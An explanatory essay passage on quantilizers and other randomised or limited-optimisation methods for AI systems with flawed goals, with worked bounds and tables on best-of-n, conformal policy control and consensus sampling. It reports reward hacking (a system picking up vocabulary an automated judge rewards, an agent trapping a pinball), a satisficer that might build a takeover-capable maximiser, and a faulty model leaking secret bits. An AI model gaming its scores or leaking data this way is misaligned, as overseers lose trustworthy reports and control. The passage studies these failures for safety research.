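Proportional chances are appealing partly because they seem fair to each theory, but fairness is a better reason for a lottery among people, because only people lose something when they are passed over. One example is the father who can attend only one of his children's events. Zollman adds the examples of a health service with more patients than treatments, a shelter with too few beds and a self-driving car that must put somebody at risk. These agents would usually look for a relevant difference first, such as who arrived earlier or who would benefit most, and draw lots only if they found none.

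The loser can still ask for another toss. Let *p* be the daughter's chance of having her father at her game, and suppose that he values equality of chances at 4*p*(1 − *p*). Before a fair coin lands, *p* is 1/2 and the value is 1, but afterwards *p* is 0 or 1 and the value is 0. By that measure he should toss again, and keep tossing until both events are over. He can stop if he counts the chances the children had at the start, because the result doesn't change those. He can also tell his daughter that a second toss would take away something her brother has already won. This answer requires him to care about how the outcome came about as well as how the children now stand, and Zollman notes that social choice theorists still disagree about which of these matters.

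### Quantilizers

The traveller knows which goals are possible, but a designer may give a machine a single goal that leaves out something important, without knowing what is missing. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer* as a safer design in a paper for a 2016 workshop.

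A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, which is a trusted source of actions. This could be everything a human trader might do, weighted by how likely the trader is to do it. The quantilizer ranks these actions by how well they serve the stated goal, keeps the best fraction *q*, and draws one of them at random in proportion to their base probabilities. It imitates the base distribution when *q* = 1 and becomes a maximiser as *q* approaches 0.

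Let *D*(*a*) be the base probability of action *a* and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The actions it keeps have a total base probability of *q*, so it divides by *q* to make their probabilities add up to 1. It never picks the rest. Hence, for every action,

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *h*(*a*) be the expected harm from action *a*, which cannot be negative. Multiplying both sides by *h*(*a*) and adding up gives

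Σ *Q*(*a*) *h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*) *h*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the base's. If *q* = 0.01, a harm with a one-in-a-million chance under the base has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance under the quantilizer. The bound holds for every possible *h*, so it applies even when nobody knows what the harm is.

Suppose a trader's plans have predicted profits spread evenly from £0 to £100. One plan in a million, the one with the highest predicted profit, crashes the market and does £100,000 of damage.

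| | Average predicted profit | Chance of a crash | Profit less expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (*q* = 1) | £50 | 1 in 1,000,000 | £49.90 |
| *q* = 0.1 | £95 | 1 in 100,000 | £94 |
| *q* = 0.01 | £99.50 | 1 in 10,000 | £89.50 |
| *q* = 0.001 | £99.95 | 1 in 1,000 | −£0.05 |
| Maximiser | £100 | Certain | −£99,900 |

The best value of *q* here is about 0.045. Finding it requires an estimate of the damage, which the designer doesn't have. *MONA* (2025), a paper on a different remedy for flawed rewards, mentions that both the fraction and the base distribution are hard to set.

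### Why the averaging argument does not settle it

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a flawed goal. In it, a text generator has three possible answers to a prompt, and the program that scores them partly rewards something irrelevant.

| | Base probability | Score | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
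| Answer 2 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Answer 3 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

A maximiser always gives answer 3, which has an acceptability of 0.40. Sampling from the base gives an average acceptability of 0.74. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 gives answer 3 with probability 0.04 and answer 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.88.

The averaging argument is still correct. The quantilizer's average score is 0.621, below answer 3's 0.64, so randomising does worse by the stated goal. A single answer also beats the mixture by the true standard, since always giving answer 1 is worth 0.9, but the designer would have to know where the score is wrong to pick it. A designer with probabilities for the possible errors could subtract the expected error from each score and choose the answer with the highest result, without randomising.

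Randomising limits the expected harm even when the designer lacks those probabilities. Suppose she knows only that the hidden harm averages at most *k* under the base. All of that harm might come from the one action that a deterministic agent picks. If that action has a base probability of one in a million, its harm could be a million times *k*. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times *k*, whichever actions are harmful. Taylor proved that no other policy with the same limit on harm scores higher on the stated goal. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that an agent that penalises unusual actions and then takes the highest-scoring one lacks this protection, because it still picks one action with certainty.

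According to MIRI, quantilizers also improve on *satisficers*, agents that accept any good enough action. One good enough action might be to build a maximiser and let it take over. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose that action if the base distribution gives it a very low probability.

### Where the protection fails

The bound covers only one draw. Over 10,000 separate decisions, a one-in-ten-thousand risk each time adds up to a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster, compared with 1 per cent under the base. The problem is worse when harm requires a combination of actions. Suppose a trading program buys or sells each day, the base makes both equally likely, and one particular ten-day sequence causes a crash. The base has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing that sequence. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 takes the higher-scoring action every day, so it is certain to follow the sequence if each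 step scores higher than the alternative. Ranking whole ten-day plans would restore the bound and limit the chance of a crash to 1 in 512, but there are many more plans than actions to rank.

A poor base distribution also makes the bound useless. If the base causes a disaster one time in 100, a limit of 100 times that rate allows certain disaster. Even a base that does no harm on balance can cause trouble, because ordinary actions might have large hidden effects, half good and half bad, and the high-scoring actions might all have bad ones. Carey shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the hidden part of an action's value has an upper limit but no lower one. If it has no limit in either direction, only copying the base gives any guarantee.

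A random choice also doesn't help if all the candidates share a fault. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes policies that all get their high reward from the same faulty state, so choosing one at random is no safer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that making extreme options improbable doesn't prevent other errors, such as carrying an umbrella to make it rain.

The cap restricts excellent actions as much as terrible ones. With *q* = 0.01, an excellent plan that a human would think of once in a million attempts comes up at most once in ten thousand.

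Carey's own tests gave mixed results. He trained agents on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards, including a pinball game where an agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers did better in all three tasks than agents trained to maximise the reward. They clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one task, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Those two included the pinball game, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee.

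### Recent work on limited optimisation

Developers of language models often use *best-of-n* sampling, a method similar to a quantilizer, in which the model writes *n* answers and a scoring program picks one. This makes no answer more than *n* times as likely as it was under the model alone. In the example with three answers, the average acceptability rises from 0.74 for one draw to 0.84 for the best of four, then falls to 0.47 for the best of 100. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.25, which has the same fourfold limit as the best of four, reaches 0.86.

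*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies this rise and fall and lists three other patterns, in which quality may keep improving, decline from the start, or fall before it rises. It proposes hedging between a high score and the model's ordinary output.

Staying close to a trusted model does not always help. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that a small shift is enough to exploit a scoring error near the model's usual behaviour. In one commercial system, a change to the instructions raised the share of explanations that passed an automated judge from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The system had picked up vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but it was no more precise at identifying defects. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise treats limits on drift from the trusted model as a central defence that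 cannot repair an unreliable score.

If someone can measure the harm, the size of the cap doesn't have to be a guess. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how much more likely any action may become than it was under a safe policy. It uses records of the safe policy's violations to estimate the risk at each limit, and raises the limit until the estimate, plus a margin, reaches the user's tolerance. In a simulated molecular design task, more than 80 per cent of an unrestricted model's proposals soon became unusable. Restricted versions with a tolerance above 60 per cent could slightly outperform it, probably because they wasted fewer trials. The guarantee that risk stays within the tolerance holds only on average, assumes that the kinds of request stay the same, and covers only recorded harms.

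*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a method for when we don't know which model to trust. It combines several models, at least *s* of which should be safe. In each round, it draws an output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest probabilities the models assign to it, divided by the average of all the models' probabilities. If it accepts nothing in *R* rounds, it gives no answer. Its risk is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models.

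Suppose one of three models has a hidden fault and produces a dangerous output half the time, while the other two produce it once in a billion attempts. Picking a model at random gives a one in six chance of the dangerous output. With *s* = 2 and *R* = 100, consensus sampling reduces this to at most one in ten million. However, the method often gives no answer when safe models word things differently, and even harmless language models may have outputs that overlap very little. The bound also applies to each prompt separately. With *R* = 100, a faulty model could leak up to about 6.7 bits of a secret in each answer, and these leaks add up over repeated calls.
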